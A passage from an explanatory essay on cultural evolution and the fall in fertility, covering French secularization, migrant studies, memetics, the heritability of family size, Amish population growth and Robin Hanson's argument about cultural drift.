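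This is strong evidence that small families spread along cultural lines, but the effect is moderate. A typical difference in language, about three steps, is associated with a delay of seven years, while the regions' dates had a standard deviation of 25 years, so most of the variation in timing must have had other causes.

Some of those causes could also explain part of the language effect. The main comparison of dates doesn't control for infant mortality, the most obvious measure of safety, because Spolaore and Wacziarg had figures for only about 300 regions. The other controls were measured at only one date, so they wouldn't capture rapid improvements in a region's schooling or wages. National laws are a less likely explanation, since the comparison is between regions of the same country.

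Spolaore and Wacziarg also point out that the number of regions with declining fertility rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, as it would if people waited until enough others had changed. This adds little evidence that people learned the behavior from others, because the curve would have the same shape if regions became safe and prosperous independently, most of them around the same time.

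A trial in London provides a different test, because it brought the same message to people in different circumstances. In 1877 the British authorities prosecuted Annie Besant and Charles Bradlaugh for selling a cheap handbook on contraception. The public debate was mostly about whether couples had a right to choose how many children to have. The economists Brian Beach and Walker Hanlon found that fertility fell in English-speaking countries after news of the trial spread, including in regions with very different economies. If circumstances triggered the decline, the trigger must have reached all those regions at about the same time, and mostly places where people spoke English.

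### Why were French couples first?

Spolaore and Wacziarg's data show how the decline spread but, as the UCLA Anderson Review points out, not why France led. France's lead is hard to reconcile with the safety explanation. Blanc's *570 million Frenchmen* describes eighteenth-century France as mostly poor, rural and illiterate, and one to two centuries behind England in these respects. About 30% of babies died before age one, and half of all children died before age five. Under the rule in the earlier example, couples should have kept having seven children.

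Yet French fertility began to fall in the 1760s, more than a century before it did in Britain, according to Blanc's estimates from family trees compiled by the public. In *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, Blanc (2023) attributes the early fall to secularization. One of his measures, the share of wills that were secular, rose from 10% in 1710 to 80% in 1780, according to Big Think. In earlier work, he found that the share of priests in an area who refused to accept the revolutionary state's authority in 1791, a sign of traditional religion, helped to predict fertility there forty years later. Places with more subscribers to Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, a major source of secular ideas, had lower fertility, even after he controlled for literacy, urbanization and industry.

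The French case is strong evidence against the idea that low child mortality or mass schooling triggered the first decline, but other circumstances could have. For example, competition over land or social position might have made large families unattractive in some districts and also weakened the Church there. In 1778 the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that his countrymen were avoiding the expense of children and no longer felt a religious or civic duty to have them. His complaint fits either explanation, because it mentions both a circumstance (the expense) and a norm (the duty).

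### Migrants and the places they left

Because the French had few children, France was short of workers and drew many immigrants from the rest of Europe. *Cultural Remittances and Modern Fertility* (Melki, Rapoport and colleagues, 2024) used censuses and citizenship records to estimate how many people from each European region lived in France between 1850 and 1930.

Immigrants who became French citizens had families closer in size to those in the part of France where they settled. But their family size was still related to fertility in the region they came from, as the transmitted account predicts. Melki and colleagues say this agrees with other studies of migrants, including work by the economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli. Studies of immigrants' daughters are especially useful because these women never lived under the conditions that might have triggered their parents' large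 families. The daughters may still have inherited other things, such as poverty or a home in a poor district, so a good study has to compare women with similar schooling and incomes.

Selective migration is a problem for all such comparisons because people who leave home are unusual. Those who already wanted a small family and a better job might have been more likely to move to France and apply for citizenship. This could explain why the new citizens resembled their French neighbors, though it doesn't so easily explain why they also resembled the people they had left behind.

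Melki and colleagues' more original finding is that when more of a region's people moved to France, fertility later fell among those who stayed behind. They followed 445 regions over time, and the estimated effect was over six times as large for French-speaking regions as for those whose languages were furthest from French. The researchers think migrants sent home new ideas about family size as well as money.

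The money could have had its own effect, for instance by paying for a nephew's schooling, and a husband working in France couldn't father a child in Italy. Melki and colleagues partly address these alternatives by comparing Italian regions with equally many migrants in France. Marital fertility within France varied from 0.27 in Lot-et-Garonne to 0.82 in Finistère in 1881, and fertility fell further in the Italian regions whose migrants had gone to the low-fertility parts. The husbands' absence doesn't explain this difference, because they were away from home wherever in France they went. Money could still explain it if the low-fertility parts of France paid better wages, but the result makes learning the more likely explanation.

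### Why did very different cultures end up with small families?

The best general argument for evoked culture may be that nearly everyone ended up with similarly small families. If norms come from local tradition, it seems odd that Catholics, Buddhists and atheists all came to have about two children. In Europe, the correlation between a region's marital fertility and its linguistic distance from French was 0.72 in the mid-nineteenth century, but by 1951–1970 it was −0.07, effectively zero. Cultural distance had affected when families became small, but they became small in every region.

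However, a norm that spread until everyone had it would also produce convergence. Most of the world now plays football, for example, because people learned it from others, not because industrial wages triggered it. Isolated populations would be more informative. If couples in a rich, safe and well-schooled society began to limit their families without having heard of anyone else who did, they could not have copied the idea. But societies usually become rich by trading with others, so such cases are hard to find.

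### How norms and circumstances work together

Nettle (2024), in *Beyond nature versus culture*, argues that the two kinds of explanation are compatible, because culture can influence people only through evolved mechanisms. Chudek and colleagues say that models of cultural evolution already allow for both learning from others and responses triggered by circumstances. Boyd and Richerson give an example from the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who worked among the Fang of Cameroon and Gabon. A Fang child has to learn from others that ghosts exist. Once she knows that ghosts have minds, she assumes without being told that they can see her and want things, as she would of anything with a mind.

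Spolaore and Wacziarg's model shows how a norm and an incentive could depend on each other in the case of family size. Suppose that a couple can have at most *n* children. Each child brings a benefit *b*, the burden of raising children grows at a rate *c*, and the couple suffer a stigma *σ* for each child by which they fall short of *n*. They choose the number of children *f* that maximizes

*bf* − (*c*/2)*f*² − *σ*(*n* − *f*)

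The best number is (*b* + *σ*)/*c*, or *n* if that is smaller. With *n* = 8 and *c* = 1, some invented values give these family sizes:

| | Strong stigma (*σ* = 6) | Weak stigma (*σ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Children useful on a farm (*b* = 8) | 8 | 8 |
| Children less useful in a town (*b* = 3) | 8 | 4 |

Family size falls only if the family moves from the farm to the town and the stigma also weakens. Since neither change has an effect alone, the fall can't be split into percentages due to culture and circumstances. Spolaore and Wacziarg cite a study by David de la Croix and Faustine Perrin in which a simple economic model explained 38% of the variation in fertility across nineteenth-century France. The other 62% can't all be attributed to culture, because it includes errors in the data and the effects of every circumstance the model left out.

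Circumstances thus influence which norms people find attractive, and norms also change circumstances. If most parents in a city pay for private tutoring, university places become harder to win without it, so a third child is expensive even for a couple who don't care what the neighbors think. Low fertility in France also affected other countries, because it left jobs for the foreigners who then took the idea of small families home.

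### How much of the fitness loss is cultural?

In Spolaore and Wacziarg's model, the stigma can only make families larger. Without it, the couple in the town would have three children, because that is all they want. If this is how fertility fell, the French example freed people from an old norm, and they then chose to have few children in response to their circumstances. Low fertility would be mainly a result of mismatch, the explanation that Irons thought had merit. The older religious norm would have kept people's genetic fitness higher than their own preferences would have, which is almost the reverse of the dual inheritance argument.

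The language-border and migrant studies can't show whether people learned from the French that small families are admirable or only that nobody would condemn them. Either way, fertility should fall first among people in contact with the French.

Part of the case for culturally caused maladaptation holds even if fertility would eventually have fallen without learning from others. Because the matched Belgian villages had similar economic conditions, the larger Flemish families are some evidence of what Walloon couples could have done. If the additional Flemish children survived and had children at the usual rate, the Walloon parents lost genetic fitness because of what they had learned. But the gap lasted only about 20 years on average before Flemish fertility began to fall too. Learning from others caused the whole loss of fitness unless fertility would have fallen anyway, in which case it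 only changed when the decline began. We cannot check which is true because we cannot observe how fertility would have changed in a Europe without France.

Imitative suicide is harder to explain by circumstances alone, because deaths rise soon after a particular news report. Circumstances could more easily explain why some Tibetans become monks, since parents may send a son to a monastery because they are short of land or animals.

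A change in the cost of raising children could better test why people have small families. A government might make childcare, housing and education much cheaper in a country where two-child families have been normal for generations. Families should soon grow if people have few children mainly because children are expensive, but most people should still stop at two if they have learned to regard that as the right number.

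## Do cultural variants pursue their own replication?

If people have learned to regard two children as the right number, we still need to explain why that number caught on and five did not. One possible answer, known as memetics, is that people pass on some ideas more readily than others, and that those ideas become common whether or not they benefit anyone. This sounds a lot like dual-inheritance theory, and some of the disagreement between supporters of the two approaches is only about words. But they also disagree about why people evolved to imitate one another, and about how far culture can lead people away from what raises their genetic fitness.

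### Memes as replicators

In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Dawkins (1976) argued that evolution by natural selection requires replicators, which need not be made of DNA. A replicator is something that produces copies of itself, with occasional changes that affect how many further copies appear. Genes are replicators, and Dawkins suggested that tunes, catchphrases, fashions and ways of making pots are too, because people imitate them. He called them memes. Memes compete for people's limited time and attention, so those that last should be the ones people copy often and fairly accurately.

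Dawkins was dissatisfied with biologists who looked for a biological advantage in every custom, for example by explaining tribal religion as a way to make hunters cooperate. He wrote that a custom may have evolved as it has "simply because it is advantageous to itself".

Dawkins's example of a meme that conflicts with genes is the celibacy of priests. If marriage takes up time a priest could spend on his parishioners, an unmarried priest can influence more boys who haven't yet decided what to do with their lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a married priest recruits one successor and a celibate priest recruits two, and that each successor lives as his teacher did. If the two kinds of priest start out equally common, there will be 32 celibate priests for every married one after five generations, although the celibate priests have no children. But if each married priest also has a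 son who follows him into the priesthood, both kinds of priest leave two successors, and celibacy has no advantage. Dawkins offered the example only for the sake of argument and gave no evidence about how priests spend their time.

Nobody in this debate thinks that ideas have aims. Dawkins wrote about genes as if they were trying to increase their numbers, but he meant that the genes whose effects we see today tend to be those that increased their numbers in the past. Similarly, "celibacy pursues its own replication" means that, of the many norms priests have taught, those that left them more time for teaching reached more boys and so are common now. No priest needs to have planned this. Dawkins thought the threat of hellfire was effective enough to seem designed by a cunning priesthood, but he doubted that priests were that clever.

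Selection among memes depends on how well they spread now, not on what happens later, so it can't prevent a future disaster. If celibacy became so common that hardly any children were left to recruit, it would keep spreading until the recruits ran out.

### Who benefits from a successful meme?

In *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, the philosopher Dennett (1990) concluded that there is no necessary connection between how well a meme replicates and how good it is for people. He thought the two usually go together, since people who habitually chose harmful ideas would not have survived. In a later essay, he classified memes as biologists classify organisms that live in or on others. Parasites lower their host's fitness, commensals leave it unchanged, and mutualists raise it. The idea for a better fishhook is a mutualist, because it helps people feed their children. A small-family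 ideal that lowers parents' genetic fitness is a parasite in this scheme, even if the parents are happy with it.

In *Gene and Meme*, the psychologist Blackmore (2024) describes the European witch trials, which killed an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 people and seem to have benefited nobody. Hofhuis and Boudry studied the trials in the German city of Trier and found that they were slow and expensive, brought the persecutors no financial gain and made whole communities miserable. They concluded that the belief in witches who made pacts with the Devil and flew to secret gatherings had acquired features that helped it spread, although nobody had designed them. The gatherings are a plausible example. If witches meet in groups, an interrogator has a reason to ask each suspect who else was there, so each trial produces new suspects.

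This partly answers Irons's point that accusers may benefit from a belief in witchcraft. But someone who got rid of a rival might have benefited in ways the records don't show. Even if nobody gained, that wouldn't favor memetics over dual-inheritance theory, which also holds that harmful beliefs can spread.

Blackmore sees a larger difference between the two theories. In her view, dual-inheritance theorists still treat genes as the ultimate beneficiaries of culture, whereas memeticists treat memes as a second replicator that may help or harm genes. Her example of a harmful meme is birth control. This example doesn't distinguish the theories, since Boyd and Richerson also regard low fertility as maladaptive and claim only that the capacity for culture raised fitness on average.

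Dawkins thought that memes would evolve as soon as brains could imitate, whether or not imitation had a genetic advantage. Blackmore argues that our large brains were a burden, which grew because people had to imitate an expanding stock of memes, and that language began as a parasite and became useful only later. These claims conflict with explanations of human evolution based on genetic advantage, but the conflict may be smaller than it looks. Blackmore accepts that the earliest memes probably had to be biologically useful. And because a larger brain uses a lot of energy, genes for it would have become rarer unless good imitators survived or reproduced better than others.

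### How learners choose between variants

In *Memes*, Boyd and Richerson complain that memeticists have been far too fascinated with natural selection. They recommend "population thinking", which means tracking the variants people in a population hold and studying all the processes, not only natural selection, that make variants more or less common.

How people choose what to learn also affects which memes spread. Henrich and McElreath distinguish content biases, which depend on the idea itself, from context biases, which depend on who holds it or how many people do. People show a content bias when they prefer steel axes to stone ones because steel cuts down a tree with much less work. Prestige bias and conformist bias are context biases. Many of these biases may have evolved because they helped people's ancestors pick up useful knowledge. If so, genes have a large indirect influence on which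 memes succeed.

Much of what people learn in this way is very useful to them. Robert Burke set out to cross Australia in 1860, and on the return journey his party ran out of food. They tried to live on nardoo, a fern whose spores they had seen Aboriginal people make into bread. The spores are toxic unless properly processed, and the explorers didn't know how to process them. Burke and his companion Wills died, although they had been eating what seemed to be enough. The method's usefulness to local people can explain why they kept teaching it, so we don't need to ask what was good for the method itself.

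But evolved biases don't guarantee that later choices will be useful. Dennett imagines a woman with a sweet tooth who buys a cookbook and then enrolls in a cookery course. The course is so badly run that she leads a student protest, then a movement for educational reform, and decides she needs a law degree. Each new goal grew out of a preference she already had, but the last has nothing to do with sugar. Henrich and McElreath allow that people can learn some of their content biases from others, and that accepting one idea may make another easier to accept. The belief that every child needs a bedroom could make people more willing to accept a two-child norm in this way.

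### Do memes have to be separate units?

Cells copy genes so accurately that a gene usually stays recognizable for many generations. A view about family size may be as vague as "two or three, if we can afford it", and it changes as people pass it on. Dawkins admitted that this was a weak point in his argument. He answered that a meme consists only of what its holders have in common. Biologists explain Darwin's theory in different ways, for example, and the meme is the part that all their versions share. Blackmore goes further and counts anything that people copy as a meme, whether or not it has clear boundaries.

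On such a loose definition, a small-family ideal can be both a meme and a cultural variant, and the choice of term makes little difference. Blackmore (2006) wondered whether Richerson and Boyd were rejecting only the word "meme", since they come very close to treating their cultural variants as replicators. In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, Gil-White accepts replicators as an aid to thinking but objects to the rule that researchers must find a replicator before applying Darwin's theory. His objection seems right, because the earlier calculations about teachers and parents needed only the number of people who held a norm, and would have worked even if everyone had worded the norm differently.

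### Do people copy ideas or reconstruct them?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber raised a more serious objection. Suppose that people in a chain each copy the previous person's drawing. If the first drawing is a scribble, it soon changes beyond recognition. If it is a slightly crooked five-pointed star, the last drawing will still be a star, because people recognize a star and draw the one they already know instead of carefully copying the lines. Much of culture may likewise be stable because people reconstruct similar ideas from imperfect evidence. Sperber calls the forms that people tend to produce "attractors", and researchers call this approach cultural attraction theory. In *Defining and explaining culture*, Sperber and Claidière (2008) discuss how much of transmission preserves information and how much constructs it anew.

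Attraction could change family-size norms by itself. Suppose that a girl who hears a family size recommended remembers a number halfway between that and two. An ideal of six children becomes four in the next generation, then three, then two and a half. Everyone's ideal ends up close to two, although nobody copied accurately or preferred to learn from people with small families. (These numbers too are invented.)

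Blackmore reports Dawkins's reply that the star supports his own view. Once people recognize a shape, they correct small errors instead of passing them on, so copying becomes more accurate. Boudry proposes asking whether the message was new to the receiver. If it was, information has passed between people, however much the receiver relied on what she already knew. Otherwise, the message only triggered an idea she already had. This distinction resembles the one between transmitted and evoked culture, and it is just as hard to apply. A woman who hears that her neighbor has stopped at two children might learn that this is acceptable, or she might only be reminded of something she had long wanted.

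Henrich and Boyd (2002) argue in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* that culture can evolve through people's choices about whom and what to copy. They say this holds even if critics are right that ideas don't come in separate units, and that people transmit ideas inaccurately and reconstruct them under the influence of attractors.

They point out that strong attractors can themselves create separate units. If people interpret every view they hear as either "stop at two" or "have as many as come", nearly everyone will hold one of these two norms. Even a weak tendency to copy teachers could then determine which norm becomes more common.

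A population can also preserve a norm that its members copy inaccurately. Suppose everyone holds a small-family norm, but learners mistake any one person's view for the opposite 20% of the time. If each learner copies one person, 80% of the next generation will hold the norm, then 68%, then 61%, and the share will keep falling toward half. If each learner instead considers 11 people and adopts the view that most of them seem to hold, the share settles at about 99%. Learners misunderstand individuals just as often, but their errors rarely add up to a wrong majority. In a similar example from Henrich and McElreath, a hunter who has a 60% chance of choosing the better weapon from his own evidence can raise it to 75% by following the majority of ten others.

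Like any conformist bias, this works against a norm that is still rare. If 10% of people held the small-family norm at the start, only about 4% would hold it in the next generation. Something else, such as the prestige of teachers, would first have to make the norm common.

Henrich and Boyd's reply shows that inaccurate copying doesn't rule out cultural evolution, but it can't show whether attraction or selective copying does more to shape a particular norm. To find out, researchers could tell the first person in one chain that seven children are ideal, and the first person in another that it is best to have none. If the ideal moves toward two in both chains, attraction is strong. If people's mistakes are as likely to raise the number as to lower it, the choice of whom to copy probably matters more.

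### What does cultural fitness measure?

Cultural fitness is supposed to describe how successfully a variant spreads, but researchers can measure that success in several ways. Dawkins suggested counting the citations of a scientific idea, the people who whistle a tune, and the sales of a style of shoe. The table shows how some possible measures would apply to a small-family ideal.

| Measure | What researchers would count | How it could mislead |
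|---|---|---|
| Copies | Pamphlets, broadcasts and conversations that recommend small families | People may ignore them |
| Bearers | People who say that two children are ideal | Some of them may have five |
| Influence | Births that would have happened without the ideal | Other circumstances also affect births |
| Duration | Generations in which someone holds the ideal | Very few people may hold it |

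Measures of a cultural variant's success can give different results, because a variant that spreads quickly may not last. Dawkins notes that stiletto heels became popular quickly and then went out of fashion, while Jewish religious laws have lasted for thousands of years. The number of births that an ideal prevents measures its effect on genetic fitness, but doesn't predict whether it will spread.

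The closest equivalent of genetic fitness for predicting spread is probably the number of new holders each present holder can expect to produce in the next generation. In the earlier example where young people gave teachers a weight of 0.3, this number was 1.16 while the small-family norm was rare, and it fell to 1 once 80% of adults held the norm. A norm's cultural fitness therefore depends partly on how common it is. Cultural fitness is also hard to measure, because someone who learned by watching 11 people has up to 11 cultural parents, and researchers have to decide how much each contributed.

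Even a good measure of cultural fitness can't explain why a norm spread if "high cultural fitness" just means that it spread. Dennett accepts that, for a memeticist, "the meme spread because it was a good replicator" is close to a tautology. He thinks memetics is useful only if it helps explain the exceptional cases in which people pass on ideas despite finding them false, ugly or harmful. One of his examples is the conspiracy theory, whose believers can explain the lack of evidence by saying that the conspirators hid it. Having this reply available should help a belief last. Researchers can check whether beliefs with such a reply do last longer, so the explanation isn't circular. Dawkins's account of celibacy is also testable, since it would be wrong if celibate priests spent no more time with boys than married priests do.

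To make such predictions, a memeticist has to know what people tend to notice, remember and repeat. Dawkins attributed the success of belief in God to its great psychological appeal, and some colleagues asked why it appeals to people's brains. He replied that they were assuming the answer had to be an advantage to genes. His reply is fair, but their question still needs an answer, which would have to describe people's learning biases. Dual-inheritance theorists already study these biases.

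### Comparing the views on small families

Dawkins's argument about priests could also apply to parents. Someone with one child usually has more free time than someone with five, and may spend some of it with other people's children. A small-family ideal could then spread without prestige bias, which requires people to admire those who hold the ideal. To test this, researchers could compare a childless retired clerk, who talks to everyone in the village but is not admired, with an admired surgeon who has one child and no time to talk. If more of the clerk's acquaintances come to want small families, time probably matters more than prestige.

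Neither result would refute memetics or dual-inheritance theory. A memeticist can count prestige among the things that help a meme spread, and a dual-inheritance theorist can add teaching time to a model. Dennett himself says that he treats memes as the ultimate beneficiaries in order to have a point of view from which to compare empirical claims, not as a bold empirical claim. So much of the dispute over whether the small-family ideal "benefits" from spreading is about wording.

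The disagreement over the limits on culture is more substantive. The biologist E. O. Wilson wrote that genes hold culture on a leash. According to Blackmore, Richerson and Boyd agree but think the dog on the leash is clever and strong. Dennett compares genes to a launching pad, from which culture can reach almost any practice, including some that would eventually make their followers die out. If Wilson is right, an ideal of having no children should be much harder to spread than an ideal of having two, because it conflicts with people's desire for children. On Dennett's view, people could learn other preferences that gradually overcome this resistance. Small families are therefore a weak test of the two views. Celibate orders require a greater sacrifice, but they have needed to persuade only a minority.

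## Does selection remove norms that lower fitness?

If Wilson was right that genes hold culture on a leash, norms that lower genetic fitness should become rarer in the long run. Parents who keep a large-family norm have more children to teach it to. Genes that incline people to have children could also spread, and societies with harmful norms could shrink or collapse, and others could take their place. But all of these processes are slow, and norms may change again before selection has had much effect.

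### How fast can a high-fertility group grow?

The Amish pass on a large-family norm mainly from parent to child. Steve Nolt, who directs the Young Center for research on Amish life at Elizabethtown College, told the public radio station WYSU (2024) that Amish families average six or seven children and that nearly 90% of those children join the church as adults. The Amish population had doubled since 2000 to about 378,000, or roughly 0.1% of Americans.

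Suppose a group like this makes up 0.1% of a population whose other members exactly replace themselves. If the group doubles every 20 years, it is only 3% of the population after a century. After ten doublings, which take 200 years, it is about a thousand times its original size and makes up half the population. If it doubles every 25 years, reaching half takes 250 years.

This assumes that nobody leaves. The table shows what happens if some do, for a group whose couples have six children each and whose generations are 28 years apart. People who leave have two children per couple, like everyone else outside the group. (Apart from the Amish figures, these numbers are invented.)

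| Children who stay | Group's doubling time | Group's eventual share of the population | Eventual average family size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 years | 100% | 6 |
| 85% | 21 years | 78% | 5.1 |
| 50% | 48 years | 25% | 3 |
| 30% | none (it shrinks) | 0% | 2 |

If couples in a high-fertility group have six children and half of the children leave, the group never becomes a majority, however long it grows. Three children stay, one more than needed to replace their parents, and the other three join the rest of the population. The group therefore adds three people to the rest of the population for every one it gains. A small-family majority can recruit from its high-fertility neighbors in this way, much as monasteries recruit from married families.

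A group's growth can depend more on the share of children who stay in it than on family size. A group that has four children per couple and keeps 90% of them grows faster than one that has six and keeps half. Selection therefore favors groups that keep their children away from outside influence, as well as groups that have many children.

*Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022) shows that a whole population can shrink even if it contains a high-fertility group. If nobody joins the group from outside, it declines whenever the number of daughters per woman, multiplied by the share of daughters who keep the norm, is below one. In the paper's example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters and other women have 0.33. Of the high-fertility women's daughters, 80% follow their mothers, and a quarter of the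 other women's daughters switch to the high-fertility norm. The population shrinks by about 1.3% per generation, even though daughters clearly resemble their mothers.

The Amish are far from that threshold. Researchers at Penn State found that Amish women have 6.1 children each and that about 85% of children stay Amish, so each woman has about 2.6 daughters who stay. The exact growth rate is less certain. The Young Center's *Population Growth* gives a lower figure of about five children per family. It also reports that the number of Amish church districts rose from 200 in 1951 to 3,115 in 2025, which would mean the population doubled every 19 years if districts stayed the same size. Donnermeyer (2015) warns in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish* that published doubling times often lack a source and that some are based on counts of districts instead of people.

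Arenberg and colleagues' argument applies better to groups whose families are only somewhat larger than average. American women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s, among the religious and the nonreligious alike. The share of Americans who called themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019. Arenberg and colleagues divided women in India into 16 groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town, and fertility was falling in every group. These groups were not isolated as the Amish are, so we can't tell from them whether isolation would have kept their families large.

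### Genes that raise fertility

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is due to genetic differences. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports that the heritability of family size was low or zero before the demographic transition. Among Danish twins, it rose from near zero to between 0.4 and 0.5 during the transition, and estimates for modern populations mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4. One possible reason is that with contraception, people who want children more have larger families. Before, sex led to children whether people wanted them or not, so the strength of that desire made little difference.

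Selection raises fertility because children from large families make up a disproportionate share of the next generation. Imagine three couples with one, two and three children. The average couple has two, but the average child grows up in a family of 2.33, because half of the six children come from the largest family. Collins and Page use a standard formula for the change from one generation to the next:

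change in fertility = *h*² × (*θ* − *f*)

Here *h*² is heritability, *f* is the average number of children, and *θ* is the size of the family in which the average child grows up. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility in the example rises by 0.1. Collins and Page assume that family sizes vary more widely than in the example. They use a Poisson distribution, for which *θ* is always one more than *f*, so their model adds 0.3 children per woman in each 30-year generation. If most couples had exactly two children, the gap between *θ* and *f* would be smaller and selection would be slower.

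Collins and Page replaced the United Nations' assumption that fertility settles around a long-term average with this formula. Including selection raised projected world fertility in 2095–2100 from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and European fertility from 1.83 to 2.46. It raised the projected world population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

The main weakness of this projection is that, once a country has gone through the demographic transition, only selection changes its fertility in the model. Arenberg and colleagues point out that fertility in such countries should then have been rising for the past half century, and it hasn't been. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find no rebound in any place where women's lifetime number of children has fallen low. They also report that the world's average birth rate fell from about 5 children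 per woman in 1950 to a little above 2 today. It fell by about 1.2 children every 30 years, four times as fast as selection raises fertility in the model.

The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, also objects that fertility in the model soon stops falling, at close to replacement level. One of the paper's authors replied there that it was fair to doubt whether fertility will rebound above replacement, and that the paper's point was that heritability acts against the decline. This more modest claim seems right. Selection can push fertility up while other changes push it down faster.

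Twin studies also provide evidence on how well parents can pass on a large-family norm by teaching it. Collins and Page report that in low-fertility populations, the family environment siblings share usually explains less of the variation in family size than genes do. Most parents therefore seem to have little lasting influence through teaching, although studies of the general population are weak evidence about a group as distinctive as the Amish. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that in France, the link between parents' and children's family sizes was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

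### Can new lifestyles keep fertility low?

In *Correlations in fertility across generations*, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014) built two models in which selection competes with cultural change. In the simpler one, people inherit a preference for a large or a small family from their parents, but can act on it only if at least one of their role models has a family of that size. Colleran's review adds that 80% of people prefer small families at the start. They still have large ones, because none of their role models has a small one. Once small families appear, they spread quickly and fertility falls. But people who prefer large families now have more children than the others, and their children inherit the preference. In a 25-generation run described in the Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014), fertility then recovers and keeps rising.

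The second model has many possible lifestyles. People can adopt one that nobody around them has, and some children's preferences differ from their parents'. Fertility again falls and then rises, but not to its original level. Kolk and colleagues conclude that low fertility will last only if new lifestyles that reduce childbearing keep appearing.

New lifestyles matter because selection only makes people resistant to the old ones. Suppose that couples who like the current small-family lifestyle have 1.5 children and the others have three, and that all children follow their parents. If 20% of couples have large families at first, average fertility is 1.8. Two generations later, half of couples have large families and the average is 2.25. Now a new lifestyle appears, perhaps one that involves a lot of travel, and wins over 60% of the couples who had resisted the old one. The share with large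 families drops back to 20%, and fertility to 1.8. If something similar happens every two generations, fertility never rises above 2.25. (These numbers are invented too.)

Collins and Page accept that new lifestyles could delay a recovery, but suspect that such lifestyles are becoming harder to find. People in rich countries have almost complete control over their fertility, very few of their children die, and women work nearly as often as men. Some people still have large families despite these conditions, so a new lifestyle would have to reduce fertility in some different way. But it is hard to predict what people will want to do instead of raising children, just as few people in 1900 would have predicted television.

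Arenberg and colleagues' example shows that low fertility could also last without any new lifestyles. It can last with only two ways of life if too few children from large families keep their parents' way of life.

### Can groups with better norms replace the others?

Cultural group selection could remove a harmful norm if societies that have it fail more often. Suppose 10% of societies have a large-family norm, and 5% of them fail each generation, compared with 10% of the others. If the surviving societies replace the failed ones in proportion to their numbers, the large-family societies need about 40 generations, or 1,000 years, to become half of the total. If both failure rates are a tenth as high, they need about 11,000 years. Replacement is much slower than the growth of a group like the Amish, unless failures are common and closely related to the norm. It can happen faster if societies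 copy successful neighbors before failing themselves.

Group selection also needs lasting differences between groups. Colleran explains that conformist bias is supposed to help maintain these differences, because people who move to a new group tend to adopt its majority's norms. But if people in every country watch the same programs and admire the same celebrities, conformity makes countries more alike, which leaves fewer differences for selection to act on. Peace and wealth also weaken selection. A country with few births can import food, borrow money and attract immigrants, so its norms may survive even if its native-born population shrinks.

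Competition between groups may not even favor large families. If small families help a society develop economically and attract immigrants, as the account mentioned earlier holds, group selection would spread low fertility instead of correcting it. Whether large or small families help a country more may depend on how countries compete. A large population is more useful to a country that needs soldiers or farmhands than to one that competes in skilled industries.

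### Hanson's argument about cultural drift

Hanson thinks modern culture has lost most of its ability to correct itself. Nothing Human's *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay based on an interview with him, quotes his argument. He argues that culture stays adaptive only if there is enough variety between cultures, and enough selection among them, to keep up with changes in the environment and in norms. He accepts that this process still works for technology and business practices, which one person or company can change alone. He worries about norms that are hard for individuals to change, such as those about marriage, work and status.

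According to Hanson, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. He says cultures "hardly ever die anymore" because people are healthy, rich and at peace. The economy now doubles in less than twenty years, and admired activists change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival. Hanson regards falling birth rates as the clearest sign that these changes are maladaptive. He predicts that population will fall, that innovation will stop within 50 to 100 years, and that descendants of groups such as the Amish and the strictly Orthodox Jewish Haredim will eventually build a new civilization.

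In *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he tried to quantify this by asking five AI language models how much faster harmful norms would be corrected if cultural evolution were as strong as it used to be. Their middle estimate was about 5.5 times faster, so he concluded that a correction that once took 50 years would now take 275. This figure is a guess, and one reader complained that the question was likely to make the models hallucinate.

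Another reader objected that plenty of subgroups still have many children, and that if they outcompete everyone else, that is the kind of cultural evolution Hanson says he wants. Hanson doesn't quite claim that selection has stopped, though I think this would be a good objection if he did. He calls differences in fertility the main remaining selection pressure on culture and says they take centuries to work, which agrees with the 200 years in the earlier example. He and the reader disagree more about whether the outcome of selection would be welcome than about whether selection is happening.

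The answer depends on what else the successful groups pass on. Selection for large families would also spread those families' other norms, including ones that make it easier to keep children away from outsiders. Someone who values scientific curiosity, as Hanson does, might regret the result even though it was adaptive. But his prediction that innovation will stop is much less certain than the arithmetic of population growth. In the interview with Walker that the essay quotes, Boyd argues that modern scientific institutions make innovation depend less on population size than it did in villages.

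### What the coming decades could show

If Collins and Page's model is right, fertility in low-fertility countries should rise by about 0.1 children per woman each decade. Women born around 2005 will have finished having children by about 2050, and the model predicts that they will have more children than women born around 1975. Geruso and Spears explain that policies that encourage births can greatly change a single year's fertility figures without changing how many children women have over their lifetimes, so researchers should compare lifetime numbers.

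Fertility could stay low even if selection continued, because new lifestyles could be canceling its effect. Researchers could check whether selection is continuing by following people who grew up in large families. If they keep having more children than other people, selection is continuing, and fertility would probably recover if new lifestyles stopped appearing. If they come to resemble everyone else, as seems to be happening in France, selection will have less and less to act on.

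At their present rate of growth, the Amish will number about 1.5 million by the mid-2060s. They can't keep finding enough farmland for a population that doubles every generation, so more of them will probably work alongside outsiders. If their children still join the church and have six children each, isolation from the wider economy wasn't necessary to maintain their norm. But if only half of the children stay, the Amish will take more than twice as long to double, and most of their descendants will live like other Americans.

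## Is culture an optimizer with its own target?

Amish parents pass on a norm of having many children, while schoolteachers may pass on a norm of having few. Both norms can spread, although only the first helps its followers leave more descendants. Some people therefore describe culture as an optimizer, a process that searches for good solutions, and say that its target differs from genetic fitness. There is fairly good evidence that culture searches for solutions, but much weaker evidence that it has a target.

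### Selecting and steering

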